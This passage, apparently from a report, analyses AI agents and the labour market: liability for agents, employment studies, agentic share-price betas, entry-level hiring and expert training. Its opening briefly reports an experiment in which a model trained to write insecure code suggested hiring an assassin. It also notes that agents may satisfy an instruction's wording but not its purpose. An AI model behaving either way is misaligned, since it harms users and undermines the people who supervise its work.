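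An agent has no career to protect, and its training can have unexpected effects. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. When asked about trouble with a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin. Supervisors therefore have to look for results that follow an instruction's wording but not its purpose. Another agent could do this only if it had information about what the client or company wanted, and much of that may not be written down.

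Other parts of management may shrink. Companies watch and reward their staff partly because most people would rather do less work. Hadfield and Koh note that developers can in principle design agents that do not shirk, which would make this kind of monitoring unnecessary.

One way to decide who pays when an AI agent causes damage is to require every agent to be registered to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. This would give firms a strong reason to pay for checking their agents' work. But few legal systems make people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Someone who acts through a representative is also normally liable only for what the representative had, or appeared to have, authority to do. If an AI agent was told to make $1 million, it is hard to say what fell outside its authority.

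Hadfield and Koh also consider treating agents as legal persons, as the law already treats corporations. People could then sue an agent, provided it had assets that a court could seize. If the owner risked only those assets, they would have less reason to pay anybody to check the agent's work.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to earn money by guaranteeing agents' work, much like insurers. These firms would need capital and good data on how often agents fail, but not necessarily many people, because an insurer that knows the failure rate can cover a thousand agents without reading their output.

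Supervising agents is so far a weak case of continuation for the fourth regularity, that new tasks for people replace lost ones. Anthropic's staff have moved into this work while their numbers kept growing, but the company favours experienced people for it, unlike the factories and offices that provided so much new work before 1980. Part of the job is to build agents that will take over the checking. An early sign of a break would be the share of meta-work starting to fall while output per employee kept rising.

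## Employment and unemployment in occupations exposed to AI

At employers growing more slowly than Anthropic, people whose tasks AI takes over may lose their jobs or struggle to find work. US unemployment was only 4.0 per cent in November 2026, which rules out a general collapse but not damage in particular occupations. Economists look for such damage by comparing jobs AI can do with jobs it can't. Most studies have found little, but a November 2026 study of job advertisements found weaker hiring at companies that investors seem to associate with agents.

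### Comparing more and less exposed jobs

Economists usually rank occupations by exposure and compare the top and bottom of the ranking before and after AI arrived, often taking ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the dividing line. If $g$ is employment growth, the estimated effect of AI is:

$$\text{effect} = (g_{\text{exposed}} - g_{\text{other}})_{\text{after}} - (g_{\text{exposed}} - g_{\text{other}})_{\text{before}}$$

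This method is called difference-in-differences. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* gives figures for the first bracket, based on data from the payroll company ADP. In the year to July 2026, employment grew by 0.1 per cent in highly exposed occupations and by 1.1 per cent in the least exposed, a gap of one percentage point. The estimated effect is −1.5 points if highly exposed occupations used to grow half a point faster than the least exposed, and zero if they were already growing a point more slowly.

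The choice of the "before" period therefore matters greatly. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022, when the pandemic had moved much of life online. An economist who uses that period as the baseline treats a boom as normal and may mistake its end for an effect of AI.

Interest rates cause a similar problem. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, which hurt technology companies with many exposed jobs. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations but that the fall began before ChatGPT's release. They concluded that rising interest rates fit the timing better.

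Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation for unemployment in occupations exposed to AI, because many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found some evidence among US graduates in the summer of 2026 that unemployment is linked to whether an occupation allows remote work. Employers might be moving such jobs abroad, for example, and the resulting unemployment would look like an effect of AI in a study that ignored remote work.

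To remove the effects of over-hiring and higher interest rates, economists often compare only companies in the same industry. This can also remove part of AI's effect. Software companies had both problems and adopted AI early, so comparing them only with each other leaves out any effect AI had on all of them.

The method can also exaggerate AI's effect on employment. Suppose 1,000 people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and AI causes ten people to move from the first group to the second. Employment falls by 1 per cent in one group and rises by 1 per cent in the other, so the estimated effect is −2 percentage points, even though nobody is out of work. If AI instead removed 5 per cent of jobs in both groups, the estimate would be zero.

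Exposure rankings also treat easy and hard tasks alike, so an average close to zero could hide large changes in opposite directions, like those computers brought for accounting clerks and inventory clerks.

### Studies that find little

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked workers directly about their use of AI rather than inferring it. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked the answers to official employment records. They found that most employers encouraged the use of chatbots but that the economic effects were minimal.

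*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, revised March 2026) rules out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2 per cent two years after the launch of ChatGPT. For a Danish employee on a standard 37-hour week, 2 per cent is about 45 minutes. According to a later abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the result also holds for intensive users, early-career jobs and workplaces that invested heavily in AI. It holds in occupations with flexible pay as well, so fixed pay scales are unlikely to be hiding an effect on earnings.

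Work did change inside these companies. A summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* describes new responsibilities in producing content, overseeing AI and connecting it to other systems. People who used chatbots also tended to move into better-paid occupations, but too few did so to raise average earnings. These changes are some evidence of reinstatement outside the AI industry. But the estimates stop at the end of 2024, when hardly anyone used agents.

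NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* describes two tests of the US labour market that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, ran with researchers at Brookings. One measures whether the shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs are changing, and the other whether unemployed people increasingly come from exposed jobs. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025) reported that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was common at work. On 14 October 2026, the lab still found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

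Peter McCrory used Anthropic's data to rank jobs by how many of their tasks people use Claude to automate. This ranking reflects actual use more closely than a rating of what AI could do. In July 2026 McCrory reported that unemployment among workers in the most automated jobs had not risen relative to other workers. Lichtenberg notes that McCrory also found no occupation in which Claude handled every task, and that US job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people.

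McCrory's comparison could miss people who never get a first job. US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted in any occupation. Fairlie and Wu partly fill this gap. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but the 2026 increase was still not significant. Their data come from the government's monthly household survey, which includes few recent graduates, so they could have missed a small increase.

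In May 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that hiring had slowed since ChatGPT's release but that job postings showed little sign of a separate decline due to AI (*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, Liberty Street Economics).

### Agents, share prices and job postings

The main evidence of an effect from agents uses job-postings data from the same company but measures exposure differently. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measured how each firm's share price moved as people used agents more, then checked whether that movement predicted how many jobs the firm advertised.

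Their data on AI use come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models and handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI traffic. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Borri and colleagues count tokens as agentic if the model's response ends with a request to use a tool, such as running code or searching a database. They estimate the following equation for each company over 26 weeks:

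$$r_i = \alpha_i + \beta_i F + \gamma_i r_m + \epsilon_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the weekly return on the company's shares and $r_m$ is the weekly return on the whole stock market, both minus the return on a safe investment. $F$ is the weekly growth in agentic tokens, $\alpha_i$ is a constant, and $\epsilon_i$ is the part of the return that the equation does not explain. The company's "agentic beta", $\beta_i$, measures its exposure. If $\beta_i$ is 0.02, the company's shares tend to return an extra 0.2 percentage points in a week when agentic tokens grow by an extra 10 percentage points.

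Borri and colleagues matched these betas with 34.8 million US job postings by 1,784 listed companies between January 2022 and July 2026. They compared companies in the same industry, adjusting for factors such as size, profits and recent share performance. The table shows the difference in posting growth associated with one standard deviation more exposure, which is roughly the gap between an average company and one more exposed than five-sixths of the others.

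| Measure of exposure | After six months | After nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | −2.11% | −3.20% |
| Agents, allowing for general AI use | −2.47% | −2.96% |
| General AI use, allowing for agents | +0.78%, not significant | −0.46%, not significant |
| Agents, measured just before Claude Code 2.0 | −4.73% | −4.33% |

The economists calculated a similar beta for general AI use from total tokens, spending and the number of users. This beta had no separate effect once they controlled for exposure to agents.

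The estimate in the last row is meant to be closer to a causal one. On 29 September 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which could work on longer tasks without supervision. Borri and colleagues fixed each company's beta just before that date, so later share movements could not affect it. Before the release, posting growth did not differ significantly between companies with high and low betas. Afterwards, those with higher betas advertised fewer jobs in every month up to June 2026. With general AI use also taken into account, the estimated reduction is 4.15 per cent over six months, or about 82 of 2,006 postings at an average company.

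The decline was 4.5 per cent for jobs below senior level and close to zero for senior ones. Jobs that required using AI tools hardly declined either. The companies did not offer lower pay, although average advertised pay can rise simply because a company advertises fewer junior jobs.

In a simpler comparison, job postings nine months after the release had risen by about 7 per cent at the quarter of companies with the lowest betas and fallen by about 1 per cent at the quarter with the highest. Most of the gap came from growth at the least exposed companies, so lower growth does not necessarily mean cuts.

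### What a share price can reveal about exposure

Some of the evidence suggests that investors, who have money at stake, know which companies can make good use of agents before those companies report results. Companies with an agentic beta one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in official filings over the next six months, a sizeable difference given that only 5.5 per cent mentioned them on average. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), an earlier paper by three of the same economists, cites research in which shares in highly exposed companies gained about 5 per cent relative to others after ChatGPT's release.

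But a share price can rise for reasons with opposite implications for jobs. Investors might expect a bank to save money by employing fewer people, or a software company to sell more and hire more. A negative beta is also hard to interpret. The companies with the lowest betas expanded their job postings most, but if their shares fell when agents spread because investors thought agents would take their customers, we would expect them to hire less.

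The betas are also imprecise. Suppose a company's shares typically move 5 per cent a week for reasons unrelated to AI or the wider market. With 26 weeks of data, chance alone would produce an apparent response of about $5/\sqrt{26}$, or 1 per cent, in a week when agentic use changes by a typical amount. The average for health companies, the most negative of any industry, is only about −0.5 per cent. But random errors like these usually make a real relationship look weaker, so they probably did not create the result.

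Other news in the same weeks is a greater concern. The 26 weeks leading up to the release of Claude Code 2.0 started at the end of March 2025, just before the US government announced sweeping tariffs. Share prices crashed and then recovered over the following weeks, while agentic use on OpenRouter rose about sevenfold between March and May. An importer's shares could, by coincidence, have recovered as agents spread, giving it a high beta, and the tariffs could later have made it advertise fewer jobs. Allowing for the overall market and the company's industry removes only part of this problem. Tariffs are unlikely to explain everything, because the six-month estimates in the first row of the table also use share prices from later periods.

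The kinds of jobs affected are not clear evidence that agents were the cause either. In the six months after the release, one standard deviation more exposure went with 2.3 per cent lower growth in postings for managers and professionals, 2.7 per cent for sales and office staff, and 2.8 per cent for production, transport and warehouse workers. The margins of error are too wide to rank these groups, but the last group does manual work, such as loading lorries, that AI agents cannot do. In technology and telecoms companies, where programmers were quick to adopt agents, the estimate was small and not statistically significant. The pattern looks more like companies holding back on hiring in general than like agents taking over particular tasks.

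Borri and colleagues also tested three existing rankings of occupations. One is based on the number of tasks on which a language model would at least halve the time needed, and another, from Anthropic, is based on the working time spent on tasks that people bring to Claude. With controls for industry and company characteristics, none of the rankings clearly predicted changes in job postings. This could mean that the rankings are poor guides to what agents do, or that agents did not cause the fall in postings.

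If agents were replacing workers, the gap in job postings would probably have widened as companies used agents more. Agentic use on OpenRouter rose about thirteenfold between January and June 2026, but the estimated gap narrowed from 7.6 to 5.4 per cent. This weakens the explanation that agents were replacing workers but does not rule it out, because companies may have cut hiring early in the expectation that agents would improve.

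The study is good evidence that agentic betas predict hiring, and weaker evidence that agents caused the slowdown. It cannot show how many jobs the economy lost, because it compares companies with each other. If high-beta companies advertised 100 fewer jobs and low-beta companies 100 more, the study would find an effect even though the total had not changed. A stronger test would use records of which companies bought agents, and when.

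### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found. If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019, the report estimates, the US would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has 31.9 million, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*.

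White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. More than half of the 1.5 million shortfall is therefore growth that the trend line predicted but that did not happen. The researchers say that companies are failing to hire these workers rather than laying them off.

The estimate depends heavily on the trend line. If growth since 2019 would have been about 0.65 percentage points a year below the trend even without AI, there would be no missing jobs. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic hiring as possible causes. The timing also makes agents an unlikely cause of the first losses. White-collar employment started to fall less than six months after ChatGPT's release, but OpenRouter recorded no agentic use until January 2025.

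The decline has lasted more than three years while other employment has grown, which makes it harder to explain as a brief correction after the pandemic. AI could have prolonged a slowdown that began for other reasons. Researchers cannot separate these causes using the total alone, because there is no comparable white-collar workforce without AI.

### Fewer hires without more unemployment

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and normally hires 100 people every six months to replace those who leave. If it cuts both job advertisements and hiring by 4.73 per cent, it takes on about 95. After six months its workforce is only 0.5 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, and nobody has lost a job. That effect would be well within the 2 per cent that Humlum and Vestergaard could not rule out.

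A larger loss could also be hard to see in Yale's data. If a third of about 163 million US workers had highly exposed jobs, and 1.5 million of them lost those jobs and found no other work, the share of workers in such jobs would fall only from 33.3 to 32.7 per cent. Ordinary shifts between occupations could hide a change of that size, especially if it took several years.

Slower hiring affects people looking for work more than people who already have it. The payroll study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* finds weaker employment among young workers in exposed occupations, even though total employment in those occupations has grown slightly. Many of these young people could have found work among the 4.4 million jobs added in the rest of the economy, though perhaps in jobs they wanted less.

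New demand may also offset some of the losses. Hampole and co-authors, cited by Borri and colleagues, found that AI reduced demand for exposed tasks, but that employees moved to other tasks and the companies using AI grew, which together offset much of the effect on employment.

The New York Fed's results are also compatible with those of Borri and colleagues, although both use job postings from the data company Lightcast. Both found little when they ranked occupations by exposure. Borri and colleagues' result appears only when they compare companies by share price, so it could reflect a real effect that the occupational rankings miss, or something else that high-beta companies have in common.

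Most of the evidence also covers too short a period to show the full effect of agents. Agentic use on OpenRouter was about 200 times higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, partly because OpenRouter itself grew. Yale's October 2026 analysis and Fairlie and Wu's summer figures are therefore more informative about agents than the Danish study, but companies may have had only months to reorganise around them. Managers can also postpone layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year, and that sceptics think managers keep people for reasons largely unrelated to output. If so, AI may already have made some existing jobs unnecessary.

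### Unemployment at the end of 2026

US unemployment fell by 0.1 percentage points to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). In the same month employers cut 6,000 jobs, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, meaning they neither had a job nor were looking for one. Over the past year the labour force has shrunk by a million.

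Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks the economy is at or near full employment, so companies have few people left to hire. Wage growth does not fit this very well, because hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, and employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to offer larger raises.

The US job losses in November do not appear to be caused by AI. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses cut 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000. Manufacturing added 13,000, helped by investment in AI. In its summary, the government said employment in every major industry changed little or not at all (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026).

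The shrinking labour force could hide some of AI's effect. But even if all the million people missing from it over the past year were counted as unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise only to about 4.6 per cent. Many of them have probably retired or left the country, so the true effect must be smaller.

McCrory's forecast that AI would cause no noticeable rise in unemployment by July 2027 is on course, with unemployment 0.2 points lower than in June 2026. Amodei's forecast from May 2025 requires unemployment to rise by at least 6 points by May 2030, an average of about 1.7 points a year. US unemployment rose faster than that after the financial crisis of 2008, by about 5 points in less than two years, so his forecast could still come true, but the latest figures show no sign that such a rise has started.

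The employment record so far shows continuation. People have mostly kept or found work even as AI has taken over more tasks, and the evidence that AI has reduced total employment is weak. A break would most likely begin with white-collar hiring. The evidence for one would be much stronger if unemployment rose faster among people from exposed jobs than among everyone else, or if the shortfall in white-collar hiring kept growing after interest rates had fallen and the effects of pandemic hiring had passed.

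## Entry-level hiring and how people become experts

When white-collar hiring slows, people who have not yet started a career lose the most. Junior lawyers, analysts and programmers have traditionally done simple work in exchange for their training, and agents now do a growing share of that work. A profession that takes on fewer beginners today will have fewer experts in ten or fifteen years. US payroll data show young workers falling behind in occupations exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to this.

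### Paying for training with simple work

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for training in general skills, because a rival can hire the workers once they are trained. Professional firms address this by having juniors bring in revenue while they learn. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. The associate accepts lower pay in return for training, and the firm recovers its costs before the associate can leave.

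This gives firms a reason to teach slowly. Luis Rayo, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, told Kellogg Insight that a master who wants years of work from a novice holds back knowledge and fills the time with menial tasks. Those tasks still have to be worth something to the master, and AI could make them worthless.

*Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, models when juniors can still trade their work for training. AI raises the amount juniors must know before their work is worth anything to a firm, but it may also make fully trained people more productive. In the model, training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than $e$ (about 2.72) times as much as a junior who knows just enough to outperform the AI.

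A simplified version shows where $e$ comes from. Suppose a trained lawyer produces $X$ a year, training takes $T$ years, and a junior can leave at any time and earn the full value of what they already know. The junior stays only if finishing is worth at least as much as leaving now. With a discount rate of $r$ a year, the most the firm can safely have taught by year $t$ is enough to produce:

$$x_t = X e^{-r(T-t)}$$

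If the firm keeps this output until training ends, its discounted value is $T X e^{-rT}$. This value is largest when training lasts $1/r$ years, so the junior starts with an output of $X/e$. AI that produces less than $X/e$ does not change the plan. If AI can produce more, the firm must start the junior at a higher level, which leaves it less to teach and less time to profit from teaching. The table uses made-up outputs and a discount rate of 10 per cent.

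| Trained person's yearly output | Output AI can match | Ratio | Years of training | Value of the junior's work to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | – | 10 | 368 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 347 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 179 |
| 250 | 80 | 3.1 | 10 | 920 |

If the partners' teaching time costs the firm 200, the firm keeps training juniors when AI can match an output of 50 but stops when AI can match 80. A ratio below $e$ therefore does not end training immediately. In the last row, AI has also made trained lawyers two and a half times as productive, and training is more profitable than ever. Kim (2026) explains in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* that a company could estimate its ratio by comparing the output of a highly trained person using AI with the output of AI alone.

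### Who pays for the missing experts

A firm that stops hiring juniors saves their salaries immediately, but the resulting shortage of experts comes much later and falls mostly on other employers and their clients. Suppose training a junior costs $500,000, of which their simple work earns back $300,000. Once trained, they are worth $1 million to any employer but have only a 30 per cent chance of staying. The firm expects to gain $300,000 for a net cost of $200,000, so it trains them. If agents take over the simple work, the net cost rises to $500,000 and the firm stops training, even though an expert would still be worth twice what the training costs. If Furman's Council had hardly any juniors, it would likewise depend on other employers to train its future senior staff.

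*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) explains why juniors mostly can't make up the difference by paying for their own training. Banks won't lend against tacit knowledge because it is hard to verify and can't be repossessed. A junior without savings can offer only labour in exchange for training, and wages cannot fall below zero. The best experts already have more applicants than places, so they cannot collect what another place would be worth to the junior who got it. When automation lets them manage with fewer juniors, they ignore the loss to those they no longer take on.

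In Ide's model the harm does not require fewer junior jobs. Suppose there are as many novices as experts, and each expert who runs a project needs five novices. Only the best fifth of experts then run projects and pass on their skill. If automation reduces the number to four, the best quarter do. Every novice still has a job and output rises at once, because more experts are producing, but some novices now learn from weaker teachers and later become weaker teachers themselves. If a few experts are far better than the rest, in the pattern statisticians call a Pareto distribution, skill grows in each generation by a factor of:

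$$n^{1/\theta}$$

Here $n$ is the number of novices per active expert, and a higher $\theta$ means fewer outstanding experts. With $\theta$ at 4, a made-up value, cutting $n$ from five to four reduces growth per generation from about 50 to 41 per cent. The effect reverses if AI saves experts enough supervision time to run more projects. An expert with two projects of four novices each teaches eight people instead of five. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of novice places better than this kind of expansion.

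Even when every market works perfectly, firms and juniors might do less training than would be best for the economy's long-run output. In *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026), automating junior work lowers juniors' pay and raises seniors' pay, because machines make the experienced people who use them more valuable. With one plausible set of values, a machine 10 per cent cheaper than a junior cuts junior pay from 40 to 36 and raises senior pay from 60 to 64.4. Total pay over a career rises slightly, but if people value pay late in life half as much as pay now, the career's value to a beginner falls from 70 to 68.2. Fewer people choose it, experienced workers become scarcer, and output eventually falls. If the machine costs only a quarter as much as the junior, senior pay reaches 151 and the career's value rises to 86, so automation reduces output this way only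 when the savings are modest.

These theories differ on whether governments should intervene. In Ide's model, top experts ignore a loss that novices bear, so a policy that kept more places open could make people better off overall. The model of Asriyan and colleagues has no such ignored loss, and any policy that prevents the fall in output hurts somebody, such as the seniors whose pay has gone up.

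### What the 19 per cent compares

The most detailed figures on young workers come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Their August 2026 revision covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure to AI and divide them into fifths.

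Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The 19 per cent figure is how far employment in the more exposed occupations fell below what it would have been had they grown as fast as the rest, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Of every 1,000 workers in this age group in November 2022, about 570 were in the more exposed occupations and 430 in the rest. By June 2026 the numbers were about 507 and 473, so total employment had fallen by only 20. If the exposed group had grown by 10 per cent, as the rest did, it would have reached 627, or 120 more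 than the actual figure. Just over half of that shortfall is a fall in the number of jobs, and the remainder is growth that did not happen. The workers counted in 2026 are also mostly different people, because anyone aged 25 in 2022 had left the age group by then.

The gap comes from fewer hires, not from firms dismissing young people from exposed jobs at a higher rate. Departures fell in both the most and least exposed occupations, and at least as much in the most exposed. However, a separate study that the three economists cite found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, so fewer hires may not fully explain the gap everywhere.

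Workers over 30 show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent. But the age at which the gap disappears may be rising. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, cites Canaries Dashboard data showing that in April 2026 employment was shrinking by 1.7 per cent a year among 31- to 34-year-olds but still growing by 2 per cent among those aged 35 to 40.

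How people use AI in an occupation also matters. The economists used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to separate automation from augmentation, which they call complementary use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more automation went with about 10 per cent lower employment growth. The figure was under 4 per cent for those aged 26 to 30 and smaller still for older workers. Augmentation had no clear relationship with employment among young people and a slightly positive one among workers over 40. This fits the idea that AI does junior workers' tasks and helps senior workers, but the records cover users of only one company's product.

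Pay has hardly moved. Real starting salaries for young people show no obvious relationship with exposure to AI, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. If employers want fewer juniors, one would expect them to offer lower pay. But they may be reluctant to cut advertised salaries, or AI may be removing easy tasks from some jobs and hard tasks from others, which could push pay in opposite directions under Autor and Thompson's theory.

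The shortfall was 15 per cent in data up to July 2025, so it has grown since then. Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13 and 16 per cent, but those came from regressions that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they are not directly comparable with the 15 per cent figure.

### How much of the gap survives

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The table shows how the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when they adjust for other differences between occupations. The sample is firms observed since 2018.

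| Allowing for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points, weakly significant |
| All three | −8.0 points, not significant |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate. Graduates as a group may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as the pandemic disrupting their studies. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree, which is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to graduates.

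During the pandemic, employment of young workers in exposed jobs rose relative to the least exposed, reaching 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022, and the remaining 17 or so took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national household survey run by the government. It shows a gap of 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's data. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because of recent changes to the survey's population weights. The 19 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable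 guide to white-collar industries but not to the whole economy.

### Interest rates, remote work or AI

Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame rising interest rates instead, because job postings were already falling before ChatGPT's release. They also argue that AI could not have reduced employment so quickly. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment as programmers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only let other companies build ChatGPT's technology into their software since March of that year, and it didn't release the version with security guarantees for businesses until August.

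They also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues move up into it.

In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, are on average less exposed to AI. The gap appears among occupations with high and low sensitivity alike. However, the sensitivity measure comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies. They also conceded a good deal on timing. When they allowed for overall changes at each firm, the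 decline became significant only in 2024, and they have since found that these firm-level estimates vary with how they process the data.

The Google economists are probably right about 2022 and early 2023. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, but a permanent cut in hiring in 2022 could also explain that growth. The age group spans four years, so smaller intakes could keep shrinking it until 2026 without any further cut. If the 2022 cut were the cause, the gap should stop growing around now. Continued growth in 2027 would point to something that is still reducing hiring, such as agents.

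Remote work is the other main possible explanation for the fall in junior hiring. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes Deming, who dates the fall to about six months before ChatGPT and thinks remote work is the more likely cause. The article also describes a New York Fed analysis that found companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely. But employment of young people has also grown more slowly in occupations that are exposed to AI and require attendance, such as bank tellers and receptionists.

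Remote work and AI may both affect the same exchange, in which juniors do simple work and firms train them. Ide cites research at a large US company in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. If remote work makes juniors harder to train and AI makes their simple work less valuable, each gives firms another reason to hire someone who already knows the job.

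### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, though one might expect it to rise sharply if firms are hiring fewer juniors. They thought this was the first summer in which AI was common enough at work for an effect to show up. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and compared 2026 with the previous four summers because unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year.

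Both results can be true because the payroll study counts jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count people who want work and have none. If a graduate who hoped to be a programmer becomes a sales assistant instead, employment in exposed occupations is lower but unemployment is no higher. In the example of 1,000 young workers, the more exposed occupations lost 63 jobs over three and a half years, while the less exposed ones gained 43. That left 20 fewer people in work, a change too small to stand out in a survey with few recent graduates.

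The periods also differ. Most of the payroll gap had opened by the summer of 2025, so earlier summers already include much of it, and comparing 2026 with them shows only further deterioration.

Graduates have had a difficult time. Stanford's policy institute SIEPR puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 per cent in early 2026. But EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, and concludes that AI is probably not the main cause. That is a fair reading of the unemployment figures, but it does not explain why exposed and less exposed jobs have diverged so much.

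### Junior and senior jobs, in America and elsewhere

Evidence from job advertisements is mixed. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior and senior roles in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022 to August 2025, and that junior postings stabilised sooner. Using more recent data, Borri and colleagues found that companies with a high agentic beta cut postings below senior level and left senior ones almost unchanged.

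Differences between employers may matter more than national totals. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. They found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, mainly because hiring slowed, while senior employment barely changed. They call this seniority-biased technological change. Anthropic's falling share of junior technical hires fits the pattern. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

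Sweden has the best data, because employers report everyone on their payroll to the tax authority each month. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to compare occupations within the same employer, which removes the effect of company-wide hiring freezes. By the first half of 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 5.5 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. Workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected. The change in departures was about a quarter as large as the fall in hiring, partly because Swedish law generally requires employers who make redundancies to start with the newest staff.

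The Swedish study supports both sides of the American dispute. Vacancies fell across the economy from April 2022, when the central bank first raised interest rates, and Lodefalk and colleagues found no clear further fall after ChatGPT appeared. Interest rates seem to explain the overall fall in vacancies but not the shift away from young workers within individual employers.

In Finland that shift has not appeared. In *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen repeated the main American analyses with data on the whole Finnish population. They found no systematic effect on young people and attributed the changes in employment to demography. When the Swedish economists adjusted their sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations, their result hardly changed. Finnish vocational training may steer young people into less exposed jobs,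 or Finnish firms may have adopted AI differently. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on early-career jobs in Denmark. Because the results differ between countries, AI alone is unlikely to determine what happens to beginners.

### An old loss or a new one

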